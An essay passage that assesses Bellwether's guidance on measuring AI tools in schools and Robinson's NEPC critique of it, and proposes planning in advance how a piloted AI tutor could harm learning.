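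Bellwether thinks schools pay too much attention to outputs because software counts them automatically. It advises schools to choose outcomes and record students' starting points before a pilot begins, and to write the evidence they expect into the contract. It also lists sample measures in five groups: reach, efficiency, effectiveness, expanded capabilities and lack of bias.

Some of Bellwether's sample outcomes are no better than outputs. Under effectiveness, it lists teachers' opinions, customer ratings and the share of students "achieving proficiency within platform," next to randomized trials and standardized tests. That proficiency is the mastery level that a student can reach with a lucky run of three correct answers. A school could follow the framework, collect this number and never give an unaided test. Bellwether could easily fix this by requiring at least one outcome to come from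 work that students do without the tool, some time after using it.

Robinson (2025) goes much further in *NEPC Review*, a critique for the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado Boulder, and calls the report "sophisticated marketing disguised as policy guidance." He points out that Bellwether relies on expert interviews without explaining how it chose the experts or what it asked them, and that most of them seem to come from technology, business and nonprofits. He also argues that the report assumes schools should adopt AI, and that logic models can hide harms because they describe only the route to success. Researchers call the missing part "dark logic," which means working out in advance how a program could do harm.

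Robinson is right about the interviews, but the distinction between outputs and outcomes doesn't depend on them, and he agrees that login rates are weak evidence of learning. He is a little unfair to Bellwether about harm. Bellwether does warn that some tools may raise short-term performance at the expense of deeper understanding, and its advice to ask what a tool is for before adopting it could lead a school to decide against buying. But almost none of its sample measures would reveal such damage.

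Before piloting an AI tutor, a school could write down how it might harm learning, an approach called dark logic. For example, students might let the tutor do the hard steps and practice less on their own. The sign would be practice scores that rise while scores on a delayed quiz without AI stay flat or fall. The school could decide before the pilot how large a fall would make it stop using the tutor. It could also compare classes that have the tutor with classes that don't.
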